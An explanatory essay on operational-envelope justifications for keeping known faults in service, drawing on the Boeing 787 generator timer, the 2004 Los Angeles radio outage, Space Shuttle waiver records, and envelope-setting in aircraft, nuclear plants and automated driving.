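# Operational-envelope justifications: accepting a known failure mode because normal operation should never trigger it

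## What an operational-envelope justification is

An operational-envelope justification is an argument for leaving a known fault in a system. Engineers know what triggers the fault and that it can cause a failure, but they keep the system in use because the trigger lies outside its operating envelope, the stated range of conditions within which someone has shown, or claims, that the system is safe. The argument is common in aviation, spaceflight and other fields where equipment stays in service for decades and redesign is slow. Two cases involving software timers show how it works, one in which the protection appears to have held and one in which it did not.

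### Two timers

In April 2015 Boeing warned airlines about a fault it had found in laboratory testing of the 787 Dreamliner's generator control units, the computers that manage the aircraft's generators. After 248 days of continuous power, a software counter in each unit overflows (runs past the largest number it can hold), and the unit enters a failsafe mode. The 787 has four main units, but if all four had been powered on at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode together and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, in any phase of flight.

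The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to deal with an unsafe condition. The directive (Federal Register, 2015) required operators to power each aircraft down at least once every 120 days, a one-hour job that the FAA estimated would cost $85. The FAA called this an interim action while Boeing wrote new software. Airliners rarely stay on for eight months without a break, according to a Flightglobal report copied into the forum thread *Boeing 787 integer overflow bug*, but the FAA required the shutdowns rather than rely on that.

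The directive does not give the counter's rate, so the usual explanation of the 248 days is an inference. James Albright, a pilot writing in BCA (2020), the magazine *Business & Commercial Aviation*, traces it to technology blogs. Suppose that the counter is a 32-bit number that ticks every hundredth of a second and reserves one bit for a plus or minus sign. It then has 31 bits to count with:

2^31 ÷ 100 = 21,474,836.48 seconds

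21,474,836.48 ÷ 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 248.55 days

The match is too close to look like chance, though the FAA has not confirmed it in either of its directives on the fault.

Boeing promised corrected software for later in 2015, according to Avionics Today's *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (2015), and the first installation instructions are dated 22 December of that year. The FAA did not require installation until its second directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), which took effect in November 2018 and gave operators another twelve months. Operators could therefore rely on the power-downs until November 2019, four and a half years after the "interim" order. Neither directive reports a 787 losing power this way in service.

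Eleven years before the Boeing warning, a similar timer cut off radio contact at the Los Angeles Air Route Traffic Control Center in Palmdale, which handles high-altitude traffic over about 178,000 square miles. At about 4:30 p.m. on 14 September 2004, the center's Voice Switching and Control System, which controllers use to talk to pilots, shut itself down. The FAA had known for more than a year that this could happen, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Human Errors Silenced Airports*. Staff in Atlanta had discovered the flaw after a computer upgrade, and the FAA had ordered technicians everywhere to reset the system by hand every 30 days, but a technician at Palmdale missed the reset. The FAA said in a statement quoted in The New York Sun's *Computer Glitch Leads to Havoc in the Skies*, "This system turns off if this check is not performed."

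The backup failed too, because someone had configured it wrongly. The outage lasted more than three hours and disrupted about 800 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Probe Radio Failure*, and the FAA investigated five cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. In one of them, according to a controllers' union official who had reviewed the radar tapes, a UPS cargo jet and a small business jet passed within two miles of each other with 100 feet of vertical separation. The UPS pilot climbed after an alert from his collision-avoidance system. Radar kept working throughout. (Albright's article has the screens going blank, which the FAA's statement contradicts.)

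Accounts of the Los Angeles timer conflict. An official of the technicians' union told the Los Angeles Times that the Microsoft software on the new computers contained a clock that deliberately shut the system down after 49.7 days. Mike Nice (2004), replying on the security mailing list Bugtraq, blamed the radio system's own application. He quoted an IEEE Spectrum article that described a millisecond countdown timer, which the upgraded control subsystem used to pace its queries to the rest of the equipment. Both accounts fit an unsigned 32-bit count of milliseconds, which wraps after 2^32 milliseconds, or 49.71 days. Microsoft's *timeGetTime function (timeapi.h)*, which documents one of the Windows clocks, gives the same figure and describes a count that returns to zero and continues. Since wrapping alone would not stop the system, a program reading the count must have mishandled it. This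 favours Nice's version, though neither account is official.

The two schedules left very different margins for error. Two 120-day intervals make 240 days, so a 787 operator could skip one power-down, do the next on time and still be eight days short of the overflow. Two 30-day intervals make 60 days, but the Los Angeles system stopped at 49.7, so one omission was enough to cause the failure.

### The vocabulary

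A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as an airliner in flight without AC power. A *failure mode* is the particular way a part stops doing its job, as when a 787 control unit drops into failsafe mode. The *trigger condition* is what must be true for the failure mode to occur, which for the 787 was 248 days without a power-down. After the 2015 directive, the aircraft's operating envelope effectively included up to 120 days of continuous power.

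A *waiver* is formal permission to operate a system that does not meet a requirement, and organisations have rules about who may grant one. The 787 directive had much the same effect in practice, since the fleet kept flying with a known fault, subject to a condition. It was not strictly a waiver, because it added a duty without lifting any.

*Normal operation* is what operators ordinarily do, and it is easy to confuse with the envelope. In 1983 Albright wrote fuel-planning software for his US Air Force squadron's Boeing 707s. He meant it to cover the aircraft's whole operating envelope, but he left out a multiplier for fast legs below 1,000 feet. The squadron flew such a mission only once every few years, so nobody noticed until he checked a crew's paperwork and found that, according to the plan, the aircraft would finish its low-level leg with 10,300 pounds more fuel than it had at the start.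 He ordered another 20,000 pounds. Nobody had justified this error, because nobody knew about it, but the planned flight was inside the envelope and outside normal operation. An engineer who argues that "we never do that" is relying on a habit, which can change without anyone breaking a rule.

### The four premises

With the two timers side by side, the argument comes apart into four premises. Call the trigger condition C.

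1. **Trigger:** the failure occurs only if C holds.
2. **Boundary:** C lies outside the operating envelope.
3. **Containment:** in actual use, the system stays inside the envelope.
4. **Persistence:** the other three premises stay true as the system, its use and its surroundings change.

If all four premises are true, the failure cannot happen, so anyone who disputes that conclusion has to dispute a premise.

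A laboratory test can show that C causes the failure, but the word "only" in the trigger premise also requires that nothing else causes it. Otherwise, avoiding C would not be enough to prevent the failure. The assumption that C is the only cause is fairly safe for a counter, because an engineer can read the code and see what the count does. It is much less safe for a chemical reaction or a crack in metal, where the testers may have found just one of several causes.

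At Los Angeles, the premise that normal operation would never reach the trigger failed. The FAA had described the trigger correctly, and a system that technicians reset every 30 days never reaches 49.7 days. But the system stayed within that limit only if a person reset it, and the technicians' union said the person responsible lacked proper training. After the outage, the FAA planned to add a warning that would sound well before the shutdown.

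The persistence premise also matters earlier in the same case. The radio system dated from the mid-1990s and originally ran on Unix computers. Staff in Atlanta found the shutdown only after the FAA had replaced those computers, so leaving the system on had apparently been harmless for years and became dangerous with the upgrade. The 30-day rule followed the discovery.

Protection can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft with a defective countdown timer. Engineers had written a patch for it, but a new release of the mission software was uploaded without the patch, so anyone still relying on it was unprotected. The more often a system changes, the more a justification depends on its protections persisting. This matters a great deal for AI models, whose operators may change the model version,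 instructions and tools many times in a year.

### Compatibility findings

Many known faults are discovered as *compatibility findings*, in which a test or analysis shows that two things that work well alone do not work well together, at least under some condition. That condition makes an envelope argument possible.

For example, aluminium bolted to stainless steel corrodes quickly where salt water bridges the joint, but hardly at all where the joint stays dry. An engineer who finds this pairing in a cabinet for a heated office may well leave it there. The trigger condition is wetness, so the justification depends on the cabinet not being moved somewhere wet, such as a ship.

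In 2004 all four cockpit displays of a Gulfstream G550 business jet went blank in flight at least once. Albright attributes the blanking to a line of code. In a directive the following year, the FAA added that electrical noise on the avionics communications bus, the shared line that carries data between units, would interfere with the displays' recovery. Pilots had to fly with the fault until new software was ready, so Gulfstream gave them a recovery procedure. If the screens had not come back after 90 seconds, they were to switch off the generators and wait 30 seconds.

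The 787 itself is an example for software interfaces, where the condition to avoid was a mixture of versions. The FAA required operators to install other software before the corrected generator software or at the same time. Every affected aircraft needed software built to version 9.3 of a common interface control document, which specifies how the aircraft's units exchange data, and some also needed new fuel-quantity software.

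### Why engineers accept a known flaw

Cost is the obvious reason to accept a known failure mode instead of fixing it, but on the 787 the sums were too small to matter much to an aircraft's owner. Based on the FAA's labour figures, the new generator software cost $425 per aircraft, and the other programs it required cost up to $1,360 more. Powering an aircraft down every 120 days cost about $260 a year, so an airline could keep doing this for almost seven years before spending as much as it would on the full set of updates.

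Delay mattered more, because in May 2015 the corrected software did not exist and 28 affected aircraft were already on the US register. The FAA could ground them or find a way to fly them safely in the meantime. Once a fleet is in service, the decision is how to handle the flaw right away, rather than whether to build it in. An instruction to switch the power off can reach every operator within days.

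A fix may also bring new faults. The Los Angeles shutdown came out of an upgrade, and the union complained that the FAA had not tested it adequately before installing it across the country. When Palmdale failed, the FAA was trying out the correction at one of its 21 centers, Seattle. That caution is reasonable, but the correction had been under way for some time and was working in Seattle, and within two days of the outage the FAA was promising it to the other 20 centers in the next month. The FAA had probably felt less urgency about the repair because the reset was easy.

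Restarts can also become routine. The FAA's *Maintenance of the Voice Switching and Control System (VSCS)* (2012), a technicians' handbook, still included a reboot of the control servers. The reboot's stated purpose was to keep Windows 2000 working properly in general, so it is not evidence that the old timer fault survived. In 2004 officials had compared the reset to rebooting a personal computer, but the 2012 procedure has about thirty steps. Technicians carry them out on one server, in a quiet period agreed with the controllers, and then repeat them on the other.

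Engineers sometimes accept a known failure mode because nobody knows of a better design. Liquid oxygen makes grease and many plastics burn fiercely, but a rocket engine that carries its own oxidiser needs a strong one, and the other strong oxidisers attack materials too. So engineers use liquid oxygen and work hard to keep grease away from it.

### A different claim from "the risk is small"

People also accept faults because the failure is improbable or would do little harm. Those can be good arguments, but they rest on different evidence. An operational-envelope justification can apply even when the trigger is certain to cause the failure and the failure would be catastrophic. The FAA, for example, warned that the 787 fault could lead to loss of control of the aircraft.

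Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Harris to modernize FAA communications displays* puts the Los Angeles radio system's availability above 0.9999999, or less than three seconds of downtime a year. A three-hour outage would use up about 3,600 years of that allowance. The day after the outage, the FAA's chief spokesman still called the system "nearly perfect". That may have been true of a system restarted every month, but the availability figure didn't predict what would happen after 50 days without a restart.

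FAA officials also argued that the consequences were mild once containment had failed. They did not believe that lives had been at risk, because other centers took over the flights as planned. Hamid Ghaffari, the controllers' union official at Palmdale, found this incomprehensible. His colleagues had watched aircraft converge on radar with no way to warn the pilots. The 30-day rule had no bearing on this dispute about severity.

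Different observations count against each argument. Suppose a maintenance log had shown one of these radio systems running for 45 days without trouble before its reset. That could have reassured someone who believed that shutdowns were rare, but it should have alarmed anyone relying on the 30-day rule, because the system had left its envelope and was reset less than five days before it would have failed.

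## Waiver rules and what the records show

People who leave a known fault in service usually have to put their reasons in writing. NASA's Space Shuttle files are a good place to see how they do it, partly because the files contain thousands of entries and partly because outsiders read them after two accidents. The first outside audit, the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), followed the loss of Challenger in 1986 and describes how a waiver came about.

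### One waiver, step by step

The contractor for each major part of the Shuttle began with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Its engineers listed the ways every unit could fail and worked out the worst possible result. If that result was loss of the crew or vehicle, the item was Criticality 1, or 1R if it had a backup. Loss of the mission made it Criticality 2 or 2R, and everything else was Criticality 3. The top four categories went onto the Critical Items List.

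NASA required every flight subsystem to be at least fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still get home after a single failure, and required that technicians be able to check that the backups worked. Each item on the list broke one of these rules, so NASA had to improve the item or waive the rule. The written case for a waiver was called the retention rationale.

NASA's February 1982 sheet for the main landing gear strut is a typical example. The strut had no backup, and if it broke on landing NASA would probably lose the vehicle, so it was Criticality 1. *Identification, Control, and Management of Critical Items Lists* (1995), a guide from Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center responsible for the Shuttle's engines and boosters, lists five parts of a typical rationale. The 1982 sheet had headings for only four.

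| Part | What it had to contain | Landing gear sheet, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Features or margins that make the failure less likely | Under the worst loading, the gear survives one landing at 207,000 pounds and a sink speed of 9.6 feet per second without its structure yielding |
| Test | Tests that would expose the causes of failure | Fatigue loads equivalent to the life of the gear, with a factor of 4.0; static tests at a vehicle weight of 227,000 pounds |
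| Inspection | Ways of finding weaknesses during manufacture and assembly | Factory inspections, and visual checks for damage between flights |
| Failure history | Past failures and what engineers did about them | A gland nut failed in drop tests, and engineers redesigned it in steel |
| Operational use | Flight rules, crew procedures, training, repairs in flight | No heading |

The first row gives the operating envelope, which is the range of weight and sink speed (how fast the Shuttle is descending when its wheels touch the runway) within which the designers claimed the strut would hold. Of the four premises, this supplies the boundary. Containment would have to come from something else, such as a limit on how much cargo the Shuttle could bring back or the way pilots flew the approach. NASA may well have had rules for both, but this sheet doesn't show what kept the Shuttle inside the envelope.

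The finished sheet went to a control board for that part of the Shuttle and then to two higher boards, which met together. After Challenger, the director of the Shuttle programme had the final signature. The committee attended some of these meetings and never saw a formal step to approve or reject a waiver. A waiver apparently went through if no one was given a further task, although NASA told the committee that the minutes did record approvals.

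### Materials, broken equipment and military hazards

NASA has a separate procedure for spacecraft materials. Its standard, NASA-STD-6016, requires designers to check each material for problems such as flammability, corrosion and reactions with the fluids it will touch. A material that fails a test can still fly under a materials usage agreement, in which the designer explains why it is acceptable in a particular part and place. For instance, a plastic that burns in the cabin's atmosphere may be harmless inside a sealed metal box where a flame can't spread. The agreement covers only that use, so a designer who wants the same plastic on an open wall panel has to justify it again. If the material could endanger the crew or the vehicle, the designer also has to show that the part won't work without it.

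Airlines use a minimum equipment list to determine which items may be out of order when an aircraft takes off, and under what restrictions. The FAA approves a master list for each aircraft type, and an airline's own list may be stricter but not looser. Typically, an aircraft with a broken weather radar may still fly if the forecast for its route shows no thunderstorms or other weather that the radar would have detected. This is an operational-envelope justification with a time limit. Depending on the item's category, the airline usually has three, ten or 120 days to make the repair. An exemption from a design rule can also be temporary, like the one Boeing requested in 2023 for the 737 MAX 7's engine anti-ice system.

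The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, focuses more on the choice of remedy. Engineers should eliminate a hazard by design or, if they can't, alter the design to reduce the risk. The next options are engineered safety devices, then warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last. By this ranking, the FAA's 120-day and 30-day power-downs were the weakest kind of remedy because they were procedures, and the alarm it planned after the Los Angeles outage was one step better.

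The standard also grades each remaining risk by the severity and probability of the harm. Under Department of Defense policy, a programme manager may accept a low or medium risk, but a serious one must go to the executive above him, and a high one to the top acquisition official of the service concerned. Representatives of the equipment's users must also agree to accept any serious or high risk.

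### What the auditors found

The Shuttle's waivers had no such grading. Before Challenger, the list held 2,369 items in Criticality 1 and 1R, and a National Research Council committee complained that NASA treated them all alike. NASA's managers replied that every item could destroy the vehicle, so all deserved the same attention. But on the Shuttle orbiter alone, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred in flight, and none had led to the predicted worst case. The committee pointed to nuclear power plants, where analysts typically identify several million sequences of events that could melt the core, but find that five to ten of them account for 90% of the risk. It feared that senior managers who divided their time equally among thousands of items would spend too little on the few that mattered most.

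By November 1987 NASA's estimate had roughly doubled, to 4,686 items, because NASA had changed its counting rules, not because the hardware had become more dangerous. Analysts now counted individual components, even identical ones, and included pressure vessels. In the main engine's turbomachinery alone, the count rose from 8 to 67. The committee worried that the public would take the larger number as a sign that the Shuttle had become less safe.

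The committee's more serious complaint was about the rationales. It found no objective criteria for accepting or rejecting one, and no independent assessment of whether the engineers who had designed a part were right to defend it. NASA's safety staff were supposed to provide a second view through a separate hazard analysis, but in most of the cases the committee reviewed, they had copied the engineers' text. NASA replied that these engineers knew the hardware best and carried the burden of proof. The committee agreed that engineering judgment was crucial, but thought it too vulnerable to outside pressure and gaps in knowledge to be relied on alone.

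After Challenger, NASA wrote a rule to keep the rationales up to date. If a change to a critical item or its analysis could affect the rationale, the boards had to review the waiver again, and the rationale had to reflect even a change in how often technicians ran a test. On paper, this was a strict answer to the persistence premise, but when the committee asked NASA and contractor staff about the rule, some were unsure how it worked and others had not heard of it. Many regarded updating a rationale as routine bookkeeping. The rule was new, which may explain some of this, but NASA had also been lax about updates before, going years without revising the hazard analyses for some important subsystems, even after design changes or dangerous failures.

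Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must hold before a countdown may finish, so they set the limits of the envelope for that day. The National Research Council found that NASA waived an average of two per launch. It recommended that NASA put most of the criteria on a no-waiver list, and specify in advance who could waive the rest and in what circumstances.

When investigators went through the list again fifteen years later, after the loss of Columbia, it held 5,396 items, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Of these, 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, or over 1,100 arguments for flying with a potentially fatal failure mode, had not been reviewed in ten years.

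The Board took the number of critical items and waivers as a sign that risk had grown substantially. I put less weight on those counts, because 4,222 is fewer than NASA's 1987 estimate, and most of the growth before then came from the new counting rules. The ten-year figure is better evidence because it does not depend on how finely anyone divides the hardware.

The Board contrasted NASA with SUBSAFE, the safety programme that the US Navy started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. The Navy kept each submarine with unproven systems to a smaller operating envelope, restricting its depth and manoeuvres until independent inspectors had recertified it. Navy programme managers could not adjust a requirement without approval from the organisation that owned it. At NASA, the Shuttle programme owned the requirements and also decided when to waive them. The Board recommended giving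 both powers to an independent technical authority.

### The 2005 purge

NASA set up such an authority, and its engineers reviewed the old waivers before the Shuttle flew again. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, described some of them to Malik (2005) in *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight*. Under a requirement from the 1970s, every piece of flight hardware that emitted electromagnetic interference needed a waiver. "Even your watch emits some interference," Hale said, and by 2005 astronauts were routinely taking laptops. Other waivers concerned designs that predated the first flight. Engineers were also still requesting new waivers, and had brought Hale 25 that week. One was for a smudge on a seal, because an engineer had wiped it off with a cloth before getting permission, which was technically a violation.

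Most of the shuttle waivers turned out to be obsolete. *NASA Internal Memo From Wayne Hale* (Hale, 2005) reports that their number fell by about 90%, from over 5,000 to fewer than 500. Several hundred had covered defective parts that no longer flew, and others duplicated paperwork held elsewhere. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) gives a starting figure of nearly 6,000 and adds that one type of problem could produce hundreds of separate waivers.

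The published counts differ. Kelly's newspaper, Florida Today, counted 1,672 waivers on critical systems when Columbia launched, about half the Board's figure, and said this was twice the number at the time of Challenger. That implies about 840 waivers in 1986, when the list already held 2,369 items in the top two categories. The newspaper must have counted differently, perhaps by grouping related waivers, but none of these sources explains the gap.

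Hale partly defended the system, arguing that NASA had more waivers than other organisations because its requirements were more exacting, and that outsiders were wrong to take the number as a sign of danger. The watch and smudge cases support his argument, since in both the waiver exposed a bad requirement and the right response was to change it. Yet in the same memo he conceded that the programme had granted too many waivers that would last its entire life, with no plan to return to the requirement. In too many others, the schedule was the only reason given for accepting a risk that nobody had quantified.

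Both kinds of waiver were in the same files, and the harmless ones made the dangerous ones harder to find. A team that investigated a serious engine malfunction on a 1999 launch had already warned that the number of waivers made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers. The purge dealt with that problem, but it did not make the Shuttle ten times safer, because deleting a waiver for a part that no longer flies does not reduce the danger of the next flight. NASA had also held a purge after Challenger, according to Kelly, and most of the waivers on file in 2003 dated from it.

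NASA's later rules address several of these faults. Under *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), a safety official can approve a waiver, but a manager senior to the requester must separately accept the risk. If the waiver would increase the risk, the request must include a plan, with dates or milestones, for reducing that risk or returning to the requirement. Staff can get a waiver quickly during an operation, but only for that operation and for a stated period, and the usual officials must review it afterwards.

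NASA's software engineering handbook advises against permanent waivers because teams often reuse a program on a later mission or give it a more critical role in the current one. The conditions that justified the waiver may then no longer hold, even if the code hasn't changed.

### What the files leave out

A waiver file contains only the faults that someone looked for. In the 1980s NASA did not perform FMEAs on software, so an FMEA would not have put a timer like the one in the 787's generator control units on the Critical Items List. A missing entry could mean that a system had no such fault or that nobody had checked.

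An uneventful history also doesn't prove much. When inspectors found contamination in a bearing cage of one Shuttle main engine, a special team used the existing analyses to argue that the engine was still safe. The engine then flew many missions with no sign of trouble. Marshall Space Flight Center presents this as a success for the method, and it may have been, but the engine could also have had a narrower margin than the team thought and never met the conditions that would have exposed it.

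Reviewers can sometimes catch an error from the paperwork alone. Reviewers of the redesigned solid rocket motor noticed that two nozzle joints were rated 1R, which assumed that a second seal would work if the first one failed. The specifications allowed defects up to 50 thousandths of an inch deep on the second sealing surface but required rework at 3 thousandths on the first. The reviewers concluded that NASA could not rely on the backup and that the joints were actually Criticality 1.

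The envelope itself is harder to verify from a file. The landing gear sheet gives a sink speed of 9.6 feet per second, and the signature at the bottom shows only that someone accepted the claim. Checking the figure would take the test data behind it, and checking that landings stay within it would take measurements from actual landings.

The rationale for the solid rocket motor's joints, written in December 1982, stated that no motor had failed in three qualification tests, five development tests or ten uses in flight, and that engineers had successfully tested 1,076 joints on the Titan III, an older rocket. The National Research Council did not dispute these figures but objected to omissions, including the differences between the two designs, the hot-gas erosion of O-ring seals on both rockets and a failure in a burst test. NASA never updated the rationale to include later erosion, even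 though managers imposed a launch constraint on the joint and waived it for each flight up to Challenger's. Engineers also had data suggesting that cold weather played a part, but those responsible apparently considered the analyses inconclusive and left them out.

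## How engineers set and enforce an operating envelope

To set a limit such as the Shuttle landing gear's 9.6 feet per second, engineers first decide which variables matter, which for the gear were weight and sink speed. They then find, by test or calculation, where the part fails. They set the limit short of that point, leaving a margin because the tests may be inaccurate and pilots don't land exactly as planned. Once they have stated the limit, they still have to choose what will keep the system within it and how anyone would notice if the system exceeded it.

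The search for the failure point supports the trigger and boundary premises, and the choice of how to keep the limit supports containment.

### Aircraft

For an airliner's structure, the main variables are airspeed and load factor, which is lift divided by weight. In a pull-up at a load factor of 2.5, or 2.5 g, everyone on board feels two and a half times as heavy as usual. Engineers draw the permitted combinations as a closed shape on the V-n diagram, a graph with speed along the bottom and load factor up the side. *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* (2016), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for large aeroplanes, requires the structure to be strong enough at every point on or inside the boundary.

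The top edge comes from a formula in which W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds:

n = 2.1 + 24,000 ÷ (W + 10,000)

The designer may not use a value below 2.5 g and need not go above 3.8 g. The formula gives exactly 2.5 g at 50,000 pounds, and the same value applies to anything heavier. At low speed, the wing stalls before it can produce that much lift, which sets the left edge of the envelope. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 150 knots in level flight can't reach 2.5 g below 150 × √2.5, or about 237 knots.

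On the right, the diagram ends at the design dive speed. The designer can keep the design cruising speed at or below 80% of it, so that a cruising speed of 340 knots needs a dive speed of at least 425. Alternatively, the designer can calculate the smallest acceptable margin between the two speeds from a plausible mishap. It is the speed an aircraft gains when it tips from steady cruise into a path 7.5 degrees lower, stays there for 20 seconds and pulls out at 1.5 g. The designer must also allow for instrument errors, differences between airframes and weather. EASA's guidance on weather includes a jet stream in which the wind changes by 90 knots over 25 nautical miles.

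Pilots get an even lower speed limit. Under EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations*, the maximum operating speed can't be higher than the design cruising speed, and it must be far enough below the dive speed to make accidentally exceeding the dive speed "highly improbable".

If an aircraft has a system that resists overspeeding, EASA lets the designer calculate the speed margin with that system working. One way to cover the system's failure is to have pilots fly more slowly while it is out of action, provided that such failures are remote and the pilots are warned. A designer may also assume lower load factors if the aircraft's features make higher ones impossible. An enforced limit can therefore replace some physical strength, but the structure then depends on the enforcement. The US rule on the speed margin, in the July 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds*, contains only the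 basic 20-second upset.

### The 1.5 factor

The diagram gives limit loads, the largest that engineers expect in service. FAA's *§ 25.305 Strength and deformation* (2010) requires the structure to carry these loads without harmful permanent bending. It must also survive ultimate loads, normally 1.5 times as large, for at least three seconds. An airliner with a limit of 2.5 g must therefore hold together at 3.75 g.

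Engineers based the 1.5 factor of safety on experience rather than theory. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace it to US Air Corps requirements of 1930. A nominal factor of 2.0 had been usual, but engineers had noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely. The factor covers accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, variable materials or manufacturing errors, so engineers can't rely on the same margin for both a gust and a misdrilled hole.

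Aircraft sometimes exceed limit load. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up in turbulence that imposed a load "considerably in excess of the design limit". In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and survived forces of up to 5 g, well beyond 3.75 g. It may have survived partly because a lightly loaded aircraft puts less force on its wings at the same g, but nobody should rely on that difference.

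### Finding a boundary in flight

Flutter is a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into a bending wing or tail and may break it. Engineers predict the speed at which it starts, check the prediction in wind tunnels and on the ground, and then approach that speed in flight. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes the usual sequence, in which the crew holds a steady speed and shakes the structure while engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They plot this damping against speed and use the trend to decide whether the next, slightly higher speed is safe.

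The method is still dangerous. Damping trends don't accurately predict behaviour at higher speeds, and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. A test that excites the structure too weakly can also miss flutter that is already possible. In one 1950s programme, rudder pulses had no effect at one speed, but small rockets set off flutter in the tail at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a Transavia PL12/T-400 passed its flutter test but shook violently on a later flight in rough weather, which excited the structure more than the test had.

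The boundary also depends on the aircraft's configuration and software. Some combinations of bombs and fuel tanks make an F-16 or F-18 oscillate and others don't, so clearing one combination doesn't clear the rest. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) report flying NASA's experimental X-56A beyond its flutter speed while active controls suppressed the vibration. In an aircraft like that, a software update could change the speed at which the structure fails.

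### Electromagnetic compatibility

Radio transmitters can upset nearby electronics. Engineers expose a device to a rising field, note the strength at which it first misbehaves (its susceptibility threshold), and compare this with the field where the device will be installed. They state the margin in decibels:

margin = 20 × log₁₀(threshold ÷ measured field)

Suppose a pump controller misreads its sensor when the electric field reaches 20 volts per metre, and a hand-held radio three metres away produces 5 volts per metre at the controller. The margin is 20 × log₁₀(4), or about 12 dB. MIL-STD-464, the US military's standard for electromagnetic effects, requires at least 6 dB (a factor of two) for safety-critical functions and 16.5 dB (a factor of almost seven) for safety around electrically fired explosives.

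With a 6 dB margin, the field at the controller must not exceed 10 volts per metre. Field strength roughly doubles when the distance halves, so the engineer bans radios within 1.5 metres and puts up a sign. Years later the plant buys radios with four times the power, which produce twice the field. A radio held at 1.5 metres then exposes the controller to 20 volts per metre, which uses up the whole margin even though everyone is obeying the sign.

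The threshold also varies with frequency, since a cable may pick up one frequency far better than nearby frequencies. A device that is immune at one frequency may fail at another in a weaker field, so engineers test the whole range in small steps.

### Chemical and nuclear plants

US process-safety rules require the owner of a plant that handles highly hazardous chemicals to record safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition. The owner must also evaluate the consequences of going outside those limits and have operating procedures that explain how to correct a deviation. Lower limits can matter as much as upper ones, because if a reactor runs too cold, the ingredients may build up unreacted and then all react at once when it warms.

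Nuclear plants set several limits for the same variable. In a typical Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor, the coolant is normally kept at 2,235 pounds per square inch. The reactor shuts down automatically at about 2,385, safety valves open at about 2,485, and the safety limit is 2,735. An operator who exceeds the safety limit must shut down and can't restart without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The automatic shutdown setting has to be low enough to allow for instrument error and the time the equipment takes to act.

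Plants also have *limiting conditions for operation*, which state what equipment must be working. If one of two emergency cooling trains fails, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it before beginning a shutdown. Losing a protective system is a departure from the envelope even if the reactor itself is running normally, because the safety analysis assumed a working spare. Operators test these systems on a schedule to detect such failures.

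### Automated driving

A self-driving car's envelope is its operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as the conditions in which a system is designed to function, such as weather, location, time of day and types of road. ISO 34503 gives developers a common way to write down an ODD, with the conditions sorted into scenery, environment and moving things such as other traffic.

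Engineers have to turn a condition like "good weather" into numbers before a computer can check it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a car that parks itself. They start from the hazard of hitting an undetected pedestrian and trace its causes back to measurable conditions. They measure fog by visibility in metres, with the worst category below 60, and count rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour. While the car drives, a statistical model combines current readings with what developers know about the detector to estimate how likely the detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is.

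They also let a program refine the boundaries using simulated drives, and their example shows why a person should check the result. One rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another, for the same light and visibility, puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it unless rain is heavy, so a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather is both inside and outside the ODD. For fast driving in very heavy rain, the rules put visibility below about 2.6 km inside the ODD and better visibility outside it. The program probably fitted quirks of the simulated drives.

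ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, accounts for the operational profile, meaning how often each condition occurs in use. Engineers rate a hazard by its severity, by how hard it would be for people to control, and by exposure to the situation in which it matters. Exposure runs from E1, for situations most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, for those on almost every drive. A hazard with the worst ratings for severity and control needs the strictest safety level, D, at E4 but only the mildest, A, at E1. A further rating, E0, covers situations so unusual that engineers consider them incredible, and hazards rated E0 need no safety level. This exemption is a clear example of an operational-envelope justification, and it depends entirely on an estimate of how people will drive.

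ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers can improve the car or narrow the ODD. They can't exclude unknown ones, so they search for them in simulation and on the road, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. No finite amount of driving can show that they have found every hazardous scenario, so the premise that only the identified conditions trigger the failure is always provisional.

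### Which limits hold

Physical limits enforce some operating envelopes, while engineers simply assume that others will hold. Like the US military's order of preference, the ranking below puts engineered devices above procedures, and it adds unenforced assumptions at the bottom.

| How the limit holds | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | A slow wing stalls before it can reach 2.5 g | The hardware and the physics behind it stay the same |
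| Interlock | A microwave oven stops when someone opens the door | The switch works, and nobody bypasses it |
| Automatic monitor with a safe fallback | A reactor shuts down at high pressure | A sensor that measures the right thing, enough time to act, and a fallback that is safe in that situation |
| Written procedure | Technicians reset a radio system every 30 days | People who know the rule, remember it and have time to follow it |
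| Bare assumption | Airliners rarely stay powered for eight months | Habits that never change |

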